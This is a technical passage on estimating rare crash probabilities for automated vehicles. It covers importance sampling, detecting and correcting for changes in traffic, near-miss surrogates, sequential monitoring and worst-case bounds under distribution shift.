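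*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a generalized Pareto curve to the largest weights and uses its shape parameter k as a finer diagnostic. The estimate is very stable when k is below 1/3. The variance is finite when k is below 1/2, and the smoothed estimate is still useful in practice up to about 0.7. In the exponential example, a sampler whose mean s is below m has k = 1 − s/m, so k < 1/2 again gives the condition s > m/2. If the sampler's tail is too light for the new traffic, a tester can therefore see the problem in the weights before the estimate becomes erratic.

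The diagnostic works because the largest weights in the sample suggest that larger ones exist. B crashes do not continue any pattern among the A crashes, so k cannot reveal them until the sampler draws one. Smoothing also adds some bias to reduce variance, and it may shrink the one large weight that revealed a new type of failure.

### Broader samplers

Ordinary simulation, which draws runs directly from p1, can bound the probability of unseen failures without assuming anything about them. If three million such runs contain no crash of a new type, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of such a crash is below one in a million. Any method that reaches the same bound with fewer runs relies on an assumption about where unseen failures lie.

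One precaution is to mix a second distribution into the sampler. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommends including the target distribution, p1. If 10% of runs come from p1, the sampling distribution q is at least a tenth of p1 everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. This rules out infinite variance but uses a tenth of the runs.

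The mixture does not help find scooter crashes, whose weight of 0.1 is already far below the limit. They come up once in about 110,000 runs instead of once in 100,000, because traffic produces them even less often than the old sampler does. The mixture protects against a tail that is too light, and it helps with an unseen failure type only if that type is fairly common in traffic.

Spreading some runs evenly over the range of every variable can do better. If B crashes fill a thousandth of that range and 10% of runs are spread evenly, a study of 10,000 runs will produce about one B crash on average, and none about a third of the time. Spreading half the runs evenly reduces the risk of missing them all to under 1%, but halves the number of A crashes. This method works only if unseen failures fill a noticeable part of the range, which becomes implausible with many variables. A failure that needs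 20 variables each to be in the upper half of its range fills only about a millionth of the combined range.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, collect critical scenarios in a library, using a stand-in model of the vehicle to judge which are dangerous, and reserve a small share of runs for scenarios outside the library. For the first test of a specific vehicle, they suggest a much larger share, such as 50%, because the stand-in may have missed scenarios that are dangerous for that vehicle. They choose the outside scenarios at random, arguing that no search can beat random sampling if the tester has no information about where the missed ones are.

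The cut-in test has two variables and 3,420 discrete scenarios, few enough for random choice to work. After the first runs, the method estimates how the vehicle differs from the stand-in and updates the library, which makes the evaluation roughly 10 to 100 times faster. It assumes that the vehicle behaves similarly in neighbouring scenarios, so it may still miss an isolated failure.

### Retuning and searching for failures

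Retuning q for p1 after traffic changes can take more runs than the estimate itself, as it did in the 2017 lane-change study. Reweighting the stored crashes would take fewer runs, but nine times in ten they include no scooter crash (B), and the retuned sampler then concentrates on A again. If they do include one, it carries 91% of the total weight, so the next sampler concentrates almost entirely on B. Further rounds can correct this once the sample contains both types.

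It is safer to start again from p1 with a milder event, such as a near miss, and tighten it round by round. Scooter near misses may now be as common as near misses with cars, so the early rounds have a good chance of including both. This assumes that unseen failures also produce near misses, but a camera that suddenly loses a pedestrian in low sun may produce none. The family of distributions also has to be flexible enough. In the experiment by Arief and colleagues, a single normal distribution missed half of the probability. A mixture of two estimated it well, but the tester had to allow for two regions in advance.

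Another option is to search for failures directly, regardless of how often they occur. In adaptive stress testing, for example, a learning algorithm controls a pedestrian crossing the road, and the simulator rewards it for creating more risk. This kind of search doesn't give a crash rate, because it may find scenarios that never happen in traffic, but the tester can add the types of failure it finds to q.

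Suppose a search finds the scooter crashes, and the tester changes the sampler so that 5% of runs land on B crashes and 47.5% on A crashes. The weight of a B crash falls from 0.1 to 0.00002. In 10,000 runs the tester expects 500 B crashes, which contribute

500 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 1 per million

The estimate is then about 2 per million, with a relative error of 2.1%. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 450 runs, compared with 2.5 million for the old sampler. The relative error for type A rises only from 1.00% to 1.05%.

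The 5% refers to runs that end in a B crash. If only half of the scooter scenarios in the new component end in one, the tester has to give that component 10% of the runs. The search also adds an amount of work that is hard to predict, and the repair covers only the crash types that the search found. A third type that both the search and the sampler miss would again leave the estimate too low, with the same narrow interval.

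### Exploring in a cheaper simulator

A tester can afford a wider search if most of it takes place in a cheap simulator. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022), in *Transfer Importance Sampling*, combine two test setups in this way. They run a few hundred scenarios in a simple simulator and fit a statistical model that predicts the probability of a collision in any scenario. They then draw scenarios from the traffic distribution and keep each with the predicted probability. The detailed simulator runs the scenarios they keep, and each collision gets the weight

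average predicted probability / predicted probability for this scenario

The faster simulator can be quite wrong without biasing the result, because the tester uses only the detailed one to determine whether a collision occurs. When traffic changes, the tester can draw scenarios from p1 instead of p0 and keep the same prediction model, as long as that model covers the new scenarios.

The researchers tested an open-source driving system called Pylot on a pedestrian who steps into the road from behind an obstacle. In the detailed 3D simulator, collisions occurred in about 0.45% of encounters. The prediction model from a 2D simulator gave a rate of 2.4%, and one from an even simpler concept model gave 26.4%. Used alone, the simpler models would have overestimated the collision rate by factors of 5 and 59.

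With the first model, the estimate in the 3D simulator soon seemed to settle, but after 495 runs the upper end of its confidence interval was about 30% below the true risk. Run 1,533 ended in a collision to which the prediction model had assigned a very low probability, and both the estimate and its variance jumped. If that probability had been 1%, for example, the collision's weight would have been 2.4, enough to raise the estimate by about a third of the true risk. Roughly 70% of collisions in the 3D simulator happened between 7 and 9 p.m., when low sun blinded the camera, an effect the 2D simulator reproduced poorly.

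The reported saving depends on stopping before that collision. Winkelmann and colleagues put the cost at $3.65, compared with $28.54 for adaptive importance sampling in the 3D simulator alone, but the $3.65 pays for only 137 runs in that simulator. At their prices, continuing through the 1,533rd run would have raised the total to about $30, erasing the saving. The concept model, which predicted too many collisions, gave a steadily converging estimate for $33.59.

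The researchers suggest raising very small predicted probabilities to guard against such surprises, although this requires more uneventful runs. They left this step out of the experiment to see how the method performs without it. Transfer importance sampling assumes that the low-compute simulator at least occasionally produces the failures that matter in the detailed one.

### Overestimating the crash set on purpose

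Deep-PrAE, short for Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, treats unexplored scenarios as crashes until there is evidence that they are safe. Arief and colleagues assume that if a system crashes in one scenario, it also crashes in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all variables. A safe run then shows that all milder scenarios are safe too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Simulate a first batch of scenarios, with any sampler that produces both crashes and safe runs.
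2. Train a neural network to separate the two, then adjust its cut-off until every scenario it calls safe is milder than some run that was in fact safe. Everything else forms an enlarged crash set, which contains the real one.
3. Find the most probable scenario in each part of the enlarged set and centre one component of q on each.
4. Estimate the probability of the enlarged set by importance sampling.

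The result is an upper bound on the crash probability, apart from a small sampling error. In the two-dimensional experiment, the bound held even though the first batch came from the badly tuned sampler that had found only one of the two failure regions.

Step 4 uses the network's classification and needs no further simulation of the vehicle. The enlarged crash set does not depend on traffic, so after a change from p0 to p1 a developer could keep it and repeat only steps 3 and 4. If scooter scenarios were unexplored, the method would count them as crashes, and the bound would rise steeply once they became common. The developer would then know to simulate more of them.

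This caution can make the bound much higher than the true rate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) compares Deep-PrAE with a version that leaves out the enlargement and one that collects the first batch in several rounds. In one test, a car cut in ahead of the automated vehicle while another car followed closely behind. In the other, a program read traffic signs in noisy images. The run counts are those needed for a relative error of 20% in the driving test and 10% in the sign test.

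| Method | Driving: estimate ÷ reference | Driving: runs | Signs: estimate ÷ reference | Signs: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation | 1 | 431,210 | 1 | 18.2 million |
| Without enlargement | 1.01 | 178,832 | 1.02 | 418,983 |
| Deep-PrAE | 5.33 | 32,044 | 14.26 | 118,370 |
| Deep-PrAE in rounds | 2.49 | 40,231 | 9.54 | 199,372 |

The bounds took fewer runs partly because a relative error of 20% allows more scatter around a larger number. The ratios for signs are rough because the reference values came from a million ordinary runs, which would contain only about two misread signs at the estimated rate. Arief and colleagues also stopped the step 3 search for signs after 72 hours with 100 components, far fewer than the full set that the theoretical guarantee requires.

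A bound five times too high may be enough to approve a vehicle that is far safer than required, but it is too loose to show which of two similar vehicles is safer. In the lecture *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) lists loose bounds in problems with many variables as a limitation and adds that the enlargement may be hard to guarantee.

The guarantee depends on more extreme scenarios never being safer. This is plausible for closing speed, but much less so for time of day. In the jaywalking test, collisions clustered between 7 and 9 in the evening, when low sun blinds the camera. If hours count upwards from midnight, a safe run at 10 in the evening would lead Deep-PrAE to classify every earlier hour as safe, including those two, when the other variables are no more extreme. A tester could describe the scenarios by the amount of glare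 instead, but would first have to know that glare causes the crashes.

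## Detecting a change in traffic and correcting for it

A tester who knows the new traffic distribution p1 can reweight the stored runs or retune the sampler, but in practice p1 is unknown. The tester must use recordings from the period p0 describes and some newer ones to judge whether traffic has changed and estimate how much more or less common each kind of scenario has become.

### What a two-sample test can show

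A two-sample test measures how much two sets of traffic recordings differ. It gives the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, usually 5%, the tester concludes that traffic has changed.

A high p-value does not show that traffic has stayed the same, because the sample may be too small to reveal a change. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, and a tester can't interpret a negative result without knowing the power. A positive result means only that the distributions differ somewhere, and the difference may be unrelated to crashes or even make them rarer.

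Classical tests compare one variable at a time, but a traffic scenario has many. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed an alternative that works with any number of variables:

1. Label the old recordings 0 and the new ones 1, and mix them.
2. Train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest.

If nothing has changed, the classifier's accuracy will be close to 50%. With n held-out recordings, the standard deviation around 50% is 1/(2√n). For 10,000 recordings that is half a percentage point, so an accuracy above about 50.8% is significant at the 5% level. The classifier also estimates the probability that each recording is new, which helps the tester find where the two sets differ.

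This convenient test loses some statistical power. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that recordings used for training cannot also count towards the result, which makes the test unsuitable for small data sets, and that accuracy is a coarse measure because it changes only in discrete steps.

### Comparing weeks and regions

Lu and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, used such a test on recordings from automated vehicles on public roads. Their main data set contains about 177,000 cut-ins, each lasting 10 to 15 seconds and involving up to 128 other road users. A neural network called an encoder compresses each recording into 64 numbers. They trained it with a second network that reconstructed the vehicles' movements from those numbers and predicted variables such as time to collision, so the encoder learned to retain this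 information.

The researchers then trained a classifier on the encodings. Its accuracy a gives a lower bound on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of scenarios:

distance ≥ 2 × (a − 1/2)

Only the best possible classifier gives the exact distance, and any other gives a lower bound. Between different weeks in the same region, the accuracy was 53.3%, so the distance was at least about 0.07. Between different regions in the same week, the accuracy was 66.5%, so the distance was at least 0.33. The exact figures depend on the classifier and on how much data it learns from. Across different amounts of training data, accuracy averaged 52.6% for weeks and 64.1% for regions. The difference between regions was larger than the difference between weeks in every variation tested.

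All these comparisons used a single version of the driving software. The encoding includes the automated vehicle's own movements, so after a software update the classifier might separate the two periods by how the vehicle drives. A change in the vehicle's responses would then look like a change in traffic.

To find out what has changed, Lu and colleagues test whether old and new recordings are evenly mixed among the nearest neighbours of each encoded scenario. They treat neighbourhoods with a clear imbalance as mismatch regions. In the comparison between weeks, these regions included U-turns, cut-ins by large vehicles, and roadworks that made the vehicle slow down.

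The researchers take this step only if the lower confidence limit of the accuracy is between 51% and 60%. The difference may be noise if the limit is lower, and the two sets differ almost everywhere if it is higher. The limit was above 60% in the comparison between regions. A developer who takes the service to a new city would therefore learn that traffic is different there, but would get no correction and would have to build a new traffic model.

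### Correcting the old results

Within each mismatch region, the old results get the weight

w = min(share of new recordings / share of old recordings, B)

where B is a cap that prevents a few results from dominating. Results outside the mismatch regions keep a weight of 1. If U-turns rise from 2% to 3% of scenarios, for example, each old result with a U-turn counts 1.5 times.

Lu and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial data. They replaced 10% of a distribution with a narrow cluster of values and estimated how often a value exceeds 1.5. The true share was 41.0%, but the data from before the change gave 34.7%. The correction raised the estimate to 39.2%, removing 71% of the error.

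For the road data, the researchers measured passenger discomfort rather than crashes. They counted a scenario as an event if a score calculated from the vehicles' movements exceeded a threshold, which happened in about 6% of cut-ins. After they corrected one week's rate to match the traffic of two later weeks, the remaining errors were 0.96% and 0.50%. They also tried the method on 13 categories of scenario, with about 90,000 recordings a day. The event rate was 1.10% on the first day and 1.15% and 1.18% on the next two. Using the first day's rate to estimate the later rates gave errors of 4.2% and 6.5%, which the correction reduced to 0.6% and 1.0%.

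If the scenarios are independent, a rate of 1.1% measured on 90,000 of them has a standard error of about 3% of its value. Chance alone could easily produce the differences between the three days. The corrected estimates also match the later days more closely than estimates from samples of this size normally would, so some of the agreement is probably luck.

The correction also depends on the two conditions that Lu and colleagues set for reweighting. The old and new scenarios must overlap, and here the expected outcome for any given encoding must stay the same. The encoder receives movements, the types and sizes of road users, and the road layout, but not the weather, so a wet month could break the second condition.

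The mismatch regions found also depend on the encoding. Lu and colleagues tried encodings of 10 and 128 numbers, and one of 64 numbers with an extra penalty during training. The classifier detected a change with all of them, at accuracies of 54% to 56%. But with 128 numbers or the penalty, the search found no mismatch regions, so there was nothing to correct. With 10 numbers, it found regions that had almost nothing in common with those from the standard encoding, yet the corrected rate was about equally accurate. An accurate correction is therefore weak evidence that the regions show what really changed.

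### Using these weights for a crash rate

In principle, a developer can use the same ratios to update a simulated crash rate. The new importance weight of a stored run is the old weight times the change in density:

p1(x)/q(x) = p0(x)/q(x) × p1(x)/p0(x)

A region large enough to contain a useful number of recordings consists mostly of scenarios much milder than a crash. In the earlier exponential example, a 10% rise in mean severity makes one-in-a-million crashes 3.5 times as common. If the tester treats the most severe 1% of cut-ins as one region, their share rises from 1% to 1.52%, so the correction multiplies the weight of every crash by 1.52. The corrected crash probability is 1.5 in a million, less than half the true value of 3.5 in a million.

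Smaller regions would follow the tail more closely but contain too few recordings. A region containing one in every 10,000 cut-ins would hold about 18 of the 177,000 in the road data. With nine from each period, the estimated ratio would have a relative error of almost 50%. The cap adds another error in the same direction. If a dangerous kind of scenario becomes ten times as common and B is 5, the correction counts only half of the crashes that kind causes.

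Fitting a new curve to the recent recordings avoids the coarse regions, but the result then depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

### How crashes can double unnoticed

A test that detects modest differences between two weeks of driving may still miss a large change in the crash rate. If crash scenarios become twice as common, from one to two in a million, and nothing else changes noticeably, the total variation distance is one in a million. Even the best possible classifier can then raise its accuracy by only half of that, from 50% to 50.00005%.

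For a test at the 5% level with 84% power, the formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab derive simplifies to

n ≈ 1.75 / (a − 1/2)²

when the accuracy a is close to one half. An accuracy of 53.3% takes about 1,600 held-out scenarios to detect. An accuracy of 50.00005% takes seven trillion.

Other changes have a large effect on crashes and are much easier to detect. If severity is exponentially distributed and its mean rises by 10%, the best classifier reaches about 51.8% accuracy. A classifier test needs roughly 5,700 scenarios to detect this change, while a test that compares the means needs fewer than 800 new scenarios if the old mean is well known.

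| Change | Classifier accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One week to another in the road data of Lu and colleagues | About 53% | Rate of discomfort differs by about 3% |
| All cut-ins 10% more severe, exponential tail | 51.8% at best | Crash probability 3.5 times as high |
| Only the crash scenarios become twice as common | 50.00005% at best | Crash probability twice as high |

The classifier's accuracy therefore does not measure danger, and a low accuracy does not rule out a dangerous change. To rule out a doubling of the crash rate this way, a tester would need to know that the distance is below one in a million, but a classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance.

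### Counting rare events

Counting the events of interest directly is far more efficient. Suppose a developer expects ten events in a batch of driving if nothing has changed, and raises an alarm at sixteen or more. If events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of a false alarm is about 5% and the probability of detecting a doubling of the event rate is 84%.

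The rarer the event, the more driving is needed to expect ten occurrences. A warning sign that occurs in one of every 10,000 scenarios requires 100,000 scenarios, and a crash that occurs in one of every million requires ten million. At the rate in the Michigan lane-change study, one closing cut-in per 7.64 miles, that is about 760,000 miles for the warning sign and 76 million for the crash.

Smaller increases are much harder to detect. With the same alarm threshold, the power is 43% for a 50% increase and 16% for a 20% increase. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the old frequency exactly. If that frequency is estimated from an earlier period of the same length, each period has to be about twice as long to give the same power.

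The developer can often count something more common than crashes. In the scooter example, the probability of a scooter crash rose from one in a billion to one in a million. If one in a thousand scooter encounters ends in a crash, the share of encounters involving a scooter must have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand. Ten thousand recorded encounters would then include about ten with scooters, whereas the old traffic would almost certainly have produced none. The developer would notice the change long before the first crash. Reweighting would still fail for lack of overlap, so the developer would next simulate scooters.

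### Near misses as warning signs

Near-crashes are the most common substitute for crashes. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) examined them in the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary drivers. It defined a near-crash as an event in which someone avoids a crash only by braking or steering close to the limits of the vehicle. Near-crashes were 10 to 15 times as frequent as crashes, so a developer who counts them needs roughly a tenth of the driving to record the same number of events.

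The researchers set two criteria for using near-crashes in place of crashes. Crashes and near-crashes must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must rise and fall together as conditions change. Ideally, the ratio of crashes to near-crashes is constant. In the 100-Car data, this ratio did not vary significantly with weather or lighting, but it did vary with traffic density, road alignment and road surface condition.

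Traffic density can greatly affect the ratio of near-crashes to crashes. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, a critique of research that relies on near-crashes, Knipling notes that 41 of the 69 crashes in the study happened in light traffic, but only 244 of the 761 near-crashes did. That is one crash for every 6 near-crashes in light traffic and one for every 18 in heavier traffic. If a city's roads become busier, near-crashes may therefore rise sharply while crashes rise little or not at all.

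*Simulating the Unseen* proposes adding near misses to crash data to make estimates more precise. If crashes have probability p and near misses have probability α, *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the improvement in relative error at

1/√(Np) → 1/√(N(p + α))

for N observations. This is the precision of the combined frequency of crashes and near misses. It applies to crashes alone only if the ratio between the two is known and stays constant, which the 100-Car data contradict for traffic density.

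Knipling also objects that near-crashes and crashes are often different kinds of event. Events involving a single vehicle, including those with parked cars and obstacles, made up 54% of the crashes in the study but 8% of the near-crashes. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. A driver who falls asleep or never sees the danger makes no evasive manoeuvre, nor does an automated vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian. Guo and colleagues accept that near-crashes and crashes are not identical, but argue that a driver's last reaction is not a cause of the event. Knipling's objection is stronger for estimating a crash rate, because the reaction determines whether a crash happens.

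Knipling accepts comparisons between closely matched events, such as hard braking and rear-end collisions in traffic. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* finds near-crashes useful specifically for modelling events of high and moderate severity. A developer can be similarly selective by keeping separate counts for cut-ins, crossing traffic and pedestrians instead of one total.

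When the developer measures the gap also matters. The gap at the moment a car crosses the lane marking mostly reflects traffic, while the smallest gap during the encounter also reflects how the automated vehicle responded. If only the smallest gap has changed, the developer should first check whether the automated vehicle's response has changed.

Hard braking is easier to record on a large scale, since phones and cars already measure speed. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, compared hard braking with police-reported crashes on stretches of road in California and Virginia. Stretches with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after allowing for road type, ramps and the number of lanes. But the coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a stretch with twice as much hard braking has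 about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California.

A rule learned in one state would therefore be badly wrong in the other. The study also compared different places rather than the same place over time. The braking data came from a recent month and the crash data from the previous ten years, so Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to factors that are fairly stable over time. These data can't show whether a rise in hard braking on a road predicts a rise in crashes there.

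### From near misses to a crash probability

A count of near misses does not by itself give a crash probability, according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of such measures. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, provides an estimate by fitting a curve to the most severe encounters and extending it to the point of collision. The review describes studies that did this with times to collision calculated from automated vehicles' own sensor data in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

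*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the usual version of the method, which needs no crash records. The analyst selects encounters with a time to collision below a threshold τ and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to how far below it they fall. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so

P(crash) = P(time to collision < τ) × (1 + ξτ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

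where σ is the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. The first factor comes from a count, and the second from the fitted curve. Suppose τ is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3 seconds. If ξ is zero, 0.67% of the selected encounters end in a crash. If ξ is −0.1, only 0.10% do. The crash probability differs by a factor of seven, although the number of near misses is the same.

The same uncertainty affects predictions of change. When one-in-a-thousand near misses become twice as common, one-in-a-million crashes become four times as common if severity is exponential and its mean has risen, but only twice as common if the tail is a power law and only its scale has grown. The near-miss count can still serve as an alarm under either assumption. For example, 10,000 cut-ins would produce an average of ten one-in-a-thousand near misses before any change. If severity is exponential and its mean rises by 10%,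 an alarm set at sixteen would detect the change 77% of the time.

The threshold that separates ordinary conflicts from extreme ones may need to change with traffic. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) estimates this threshold from the data. At three intersections with traffic lights in Surrey, British Columbia, it varied from one signal cycle to the next as traffic changed. If the threshold is fixed, part of an apparent rise in extreme conflicts may only reflect denser traffic.

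### Monitoring week after week

A fleet continually sends back new recordings, so a developer will want to repeat the test, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If traffic never changes and each week's recordings are tested separately at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Adding each week's recordings to the earlier ones makes successive tests overlap, so this probability grows more slowly, but it still grows with every test.

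Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the problem with repeated checks using a simulated coin that landed heads 60% of the time. A standard 90% confidence bound was reliable when checked once at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as the data came in, the share of sequences with at least one error soon exceeded 10%. The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed error among all the tests, but this greatly reduces power because it doesn't account for how much the tests have in common.

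Sequential tests are designed for repeated looks. One way to build such a test for crashes is to keep a score that starts at 1. Each crash doubles the score, and each scenario without a crash multiplies it by slightly less than 1. If p is the old crash probability, the score after n scenarios with k crashes is about

2^k × e^(−np)

While the crash probability remains p, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Its average stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The developer can therefore check the score after every scenario, raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and keep the total false-alarm probability at or below 5%. The betting-based bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas use follow the same principle but do not require knowing the exact distribution of the data.

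Being free to look at any time raises the alarm threshold only slightly here. At the point where the developer expects ten crashes, the alarm requires 19 crashes instead of 16. If the crash probability is two in a million from the start, rather than the expected one in a million, the alarm comes after about nine million scenarios on average.

A late change is harder to detect because the score shrinks while the crash rate stays the same. After 100 expected crashes and 100 actual ones, the score has fallen to about 5 in 100 trillion, and it would take a long time to recover even if the crash rate then doubled. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to start a new test at every step and raise the alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability δ, the average time to the first false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With weekly starts and δ at 5%, the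 guaranteed average is only 20 weeks. To raise it to five years, the developer must lower δ to about 0.4%, which increases the average delay in detecting a doubling from about nine million scenarios to about 15 million.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also argue that a monitor should respond only to harmful changes. Their test raises an alarm when the average loss, such as the share of wrong predictions, has risen by more than a preset tolerance. In one experiment, they distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digits looked the least serious to a human, but it was the only distortion that consistently harmed the classifier. A two-sample test on the images could have flagged every distortion. For a driving system, the equivalent is testing whether crashes or closely matched near misses have become more common, and using tests on the whole traffic distribution mainly to find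 out why.

This approach works only if the outcome of each case is known. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) handles missing outcomes by tracking how often an estimate of the error exceeds a threshold. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise limits false alarms, and tries to shorten the delay before a correct alarm. A monitored fleet rarely fails to record a crash, so missing outcomes are a smaller problem here than the rarity of crashes.

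### Detectors inside the vehicle

Some vehicles carry monitors that detect unusual inputs rather than changes in traffic. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that checks single camera images. A large pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and a statistical model scores how typical that vector is of the images used to train the vehicle's perception system. If the score is too low, the monitor flags the image. In the paper's tests, discarding flagged images improved the performance of a network that labels the objects in a scene.

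Such a monitor can warn a vehicle that it may be leaving its operational design domain. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. But the monitor evaluates each image separately and does not track how often familiar situations occur. If hard cut-ins become twice as common, and each one looks like many in the training data, the monitor will not flag them even though the crash rate doubles. It may also flag a single strange image, which is not evidence that traffic has changed.

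A developer can learn about traffic from flags by counting them across a fleet. If the count rises, the vehicles may be encountering a kind of road user that the old recordings do not contain. The developer can apply the same sequential test to the count that they use for crashes, then look at the flagged images to decide what to simulate.

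## Bounds that allow for unknown changes

A crash rate can double before any test on traffic data reveals a change. Instead of publishing one estimate for p0, a developer can publish the highest crash probability under any traffic distribution that still seems possible. The developer must first say which distributions those are. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026) defines an ambiguity set as a neighbourhood of a baseline model that contains "other plausible models that one is not willing to rule out". With p0 as the baseline and U as the set, the worst case is

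P_worst = max over p in U of ∫ I(x) p(x) dx

U usually contains every distribution within a chosen distance, called the radius, of p0. If the present distribution p1 lies in U, the true crash probability per encounter cannot exceed P_worst. This bound holds for one version of the software.

### Two ways to measure distance

Relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p(x)/p0(x)) over scenarios x drawn from p. If p includes scenarios that are impossible under p0, the ratio is infinite and so is the distance. For example, if p0 gives electric scooters a probability of zero, an ambiguity set based on relative entropy excludes all traffic with scooters, however large the radius.

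*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) avoids this restriction by using transport distances. These treat probability as material that can be moved from one scenario to another, including to scenarios that never occur under p0, such as encounters with scooters. The best known is the Wasserstein distance. The version used below is the square root of the average squared move, for the way of turning one distribution into the other that makes this average smallest. Moving 1% of encounters by one unit gives an average squared move of 0.01 and a distance of 0.1.

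The bound depends on how far apart the tester decides any two scenarios are. The tester has to choose, for example, how many metres of gap correspond to one metre per second of closing speed, and how far a scooter is from a bicycle.

Relative entropy needs no such scale. Blanchet and Murthy's *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) derives the worst distribution for a tail probability. It multiplies the density of every crash scenario by the same factor and slightly lowers the density of everything else. If the nominal crash probability, the one under p0, is P and the radius is η, the worst case Q is the solution above P of

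Q ln(Q/P) + (1 − Q) ln((1 − Q)/(1 − P)) = η

This equation does not depend on the shape of the crash set, so a tester can apply it to any estimated P. For P = 2.87 in ten million and η = 0.005, Q is about 0.00073, or 2,500 times P.

### The enlarged crash set

For the Wasserstein distance, the worst case depends on how close scenarios are to a crash. The radius δ limits how much probability can be moved and how far, so moving the scenarios closest to a crash raises the crash probability most. The worst distribution therefore moves every scenario within some distance u of a crash to the nearest crash and leaves the others unchanged. Its crash probability equals the nominal probability of all scenarios within u of a crash.

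If d(x) is the distance from scenario x to the nearest crash, and zero inside the crash set, the budget runs out when

∫ d(x)² p0(x) dx, taken over all x with d(x) ≤ u, equals δ²

The tester solves this for u and then calculates the probability under p0 that d(x) ≤ u, which means searching for one number instead of searching over infinitely many distributions.

As an example, let severity x have a standard normal distribution, let the vehicle crash whenever x is at least 5, and set the radius to 0.1. The nominal crash probability is 2.87 in ten million. The distance to a crash is 5 − x, and the enlarged set begins at a = 5 − u. Apart from a negligible term, the budget used is

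26 Q(a) − (10 − a) φ(a)

where Q(a) is now the probability of exceeding a and φ(a) is the normal density there. The budget is 0.1² = 0.01.

| Enlargement u | Start of enlarged set a | Budget used | Probability beyond a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.000 | 3.000 | 0.0041 | 0.00135 |
| 2.214 | 2.786 | 0.0100 | 0.00267 |
| 2.500 | 2.500 | 0.0300 | 0.00621 |

The second row uses exactly the budget, so the worst-case probability is 2.67 in a thousand, about 9,300 times the nominal probability. A rough check is consistent with this. If 0.267% of encounters share a budget of 0.01, their average squared move is 0.01/0.00267 = 3.75, which makes a typical move about 1.9. That is plausible because the moves range from 0 to 2.2 and most of the affected encounters start near the far end of that range.

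A worst case this high is consistent with the inverse-square limit that Ahn and colleagues prove. If the nearest crash is r standard deviations from the centre of traffic, r² × P_worst stays at or above δ² in the limit of large r. In one dimension, the reason is that moving an encounter from the centre to the crash set uses r² of the budget, so a share of δ²/r² can always be moved. For r = 5 that share is 0.0004, and the true worst case is higher because encounters closer to the crash set use less of the budget. At r = 10 the nominal probability has fallen to about 8 in 10²⁴, but the worst case is still 0.00025, roughly a tenth of its value at r = 5.

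### Estimating the worst case by simulation

With many variables, neither the budget equation nor the final probability has a simple formula, and both involve rare events. Ahn and colleagues estimate them together with a method they call distributionally robust importance sampling. They assume that traffic follows a standard normal distribution, after rescaling if necessary, and that the crash set is convex, meaning that every scenario on a straight line between two crashes is also a crash.

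1. Rotate the variables so that the crash nearest the centre of traffic lies on the first axis, at distance r.
2. Draw N numbers Y from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and draw the remaining variables from the normal distribution.
3. For a trial enlargement u, set the first variable to (r − u) + Y/(r − u). All draws then lie just beyond the earliest point at which the enlarged set can begin. Give each its usual importance weight.
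4. Calculate the weighted average of d(x)² over the draws, counting those farther than u from a crash as zero. Adjust u until the average equals δ².
5. Add up the weights of the draws inside the enlarged set and divide by N.

The search reuses the random numbers from step 2 for every trial value of u, so it needs no further sampling. Ahn and colleagues prove that, for a fixed, large number of draws, the relative error shrinks towards zero as the event becomes rarer, which few rare-event methods achieve.

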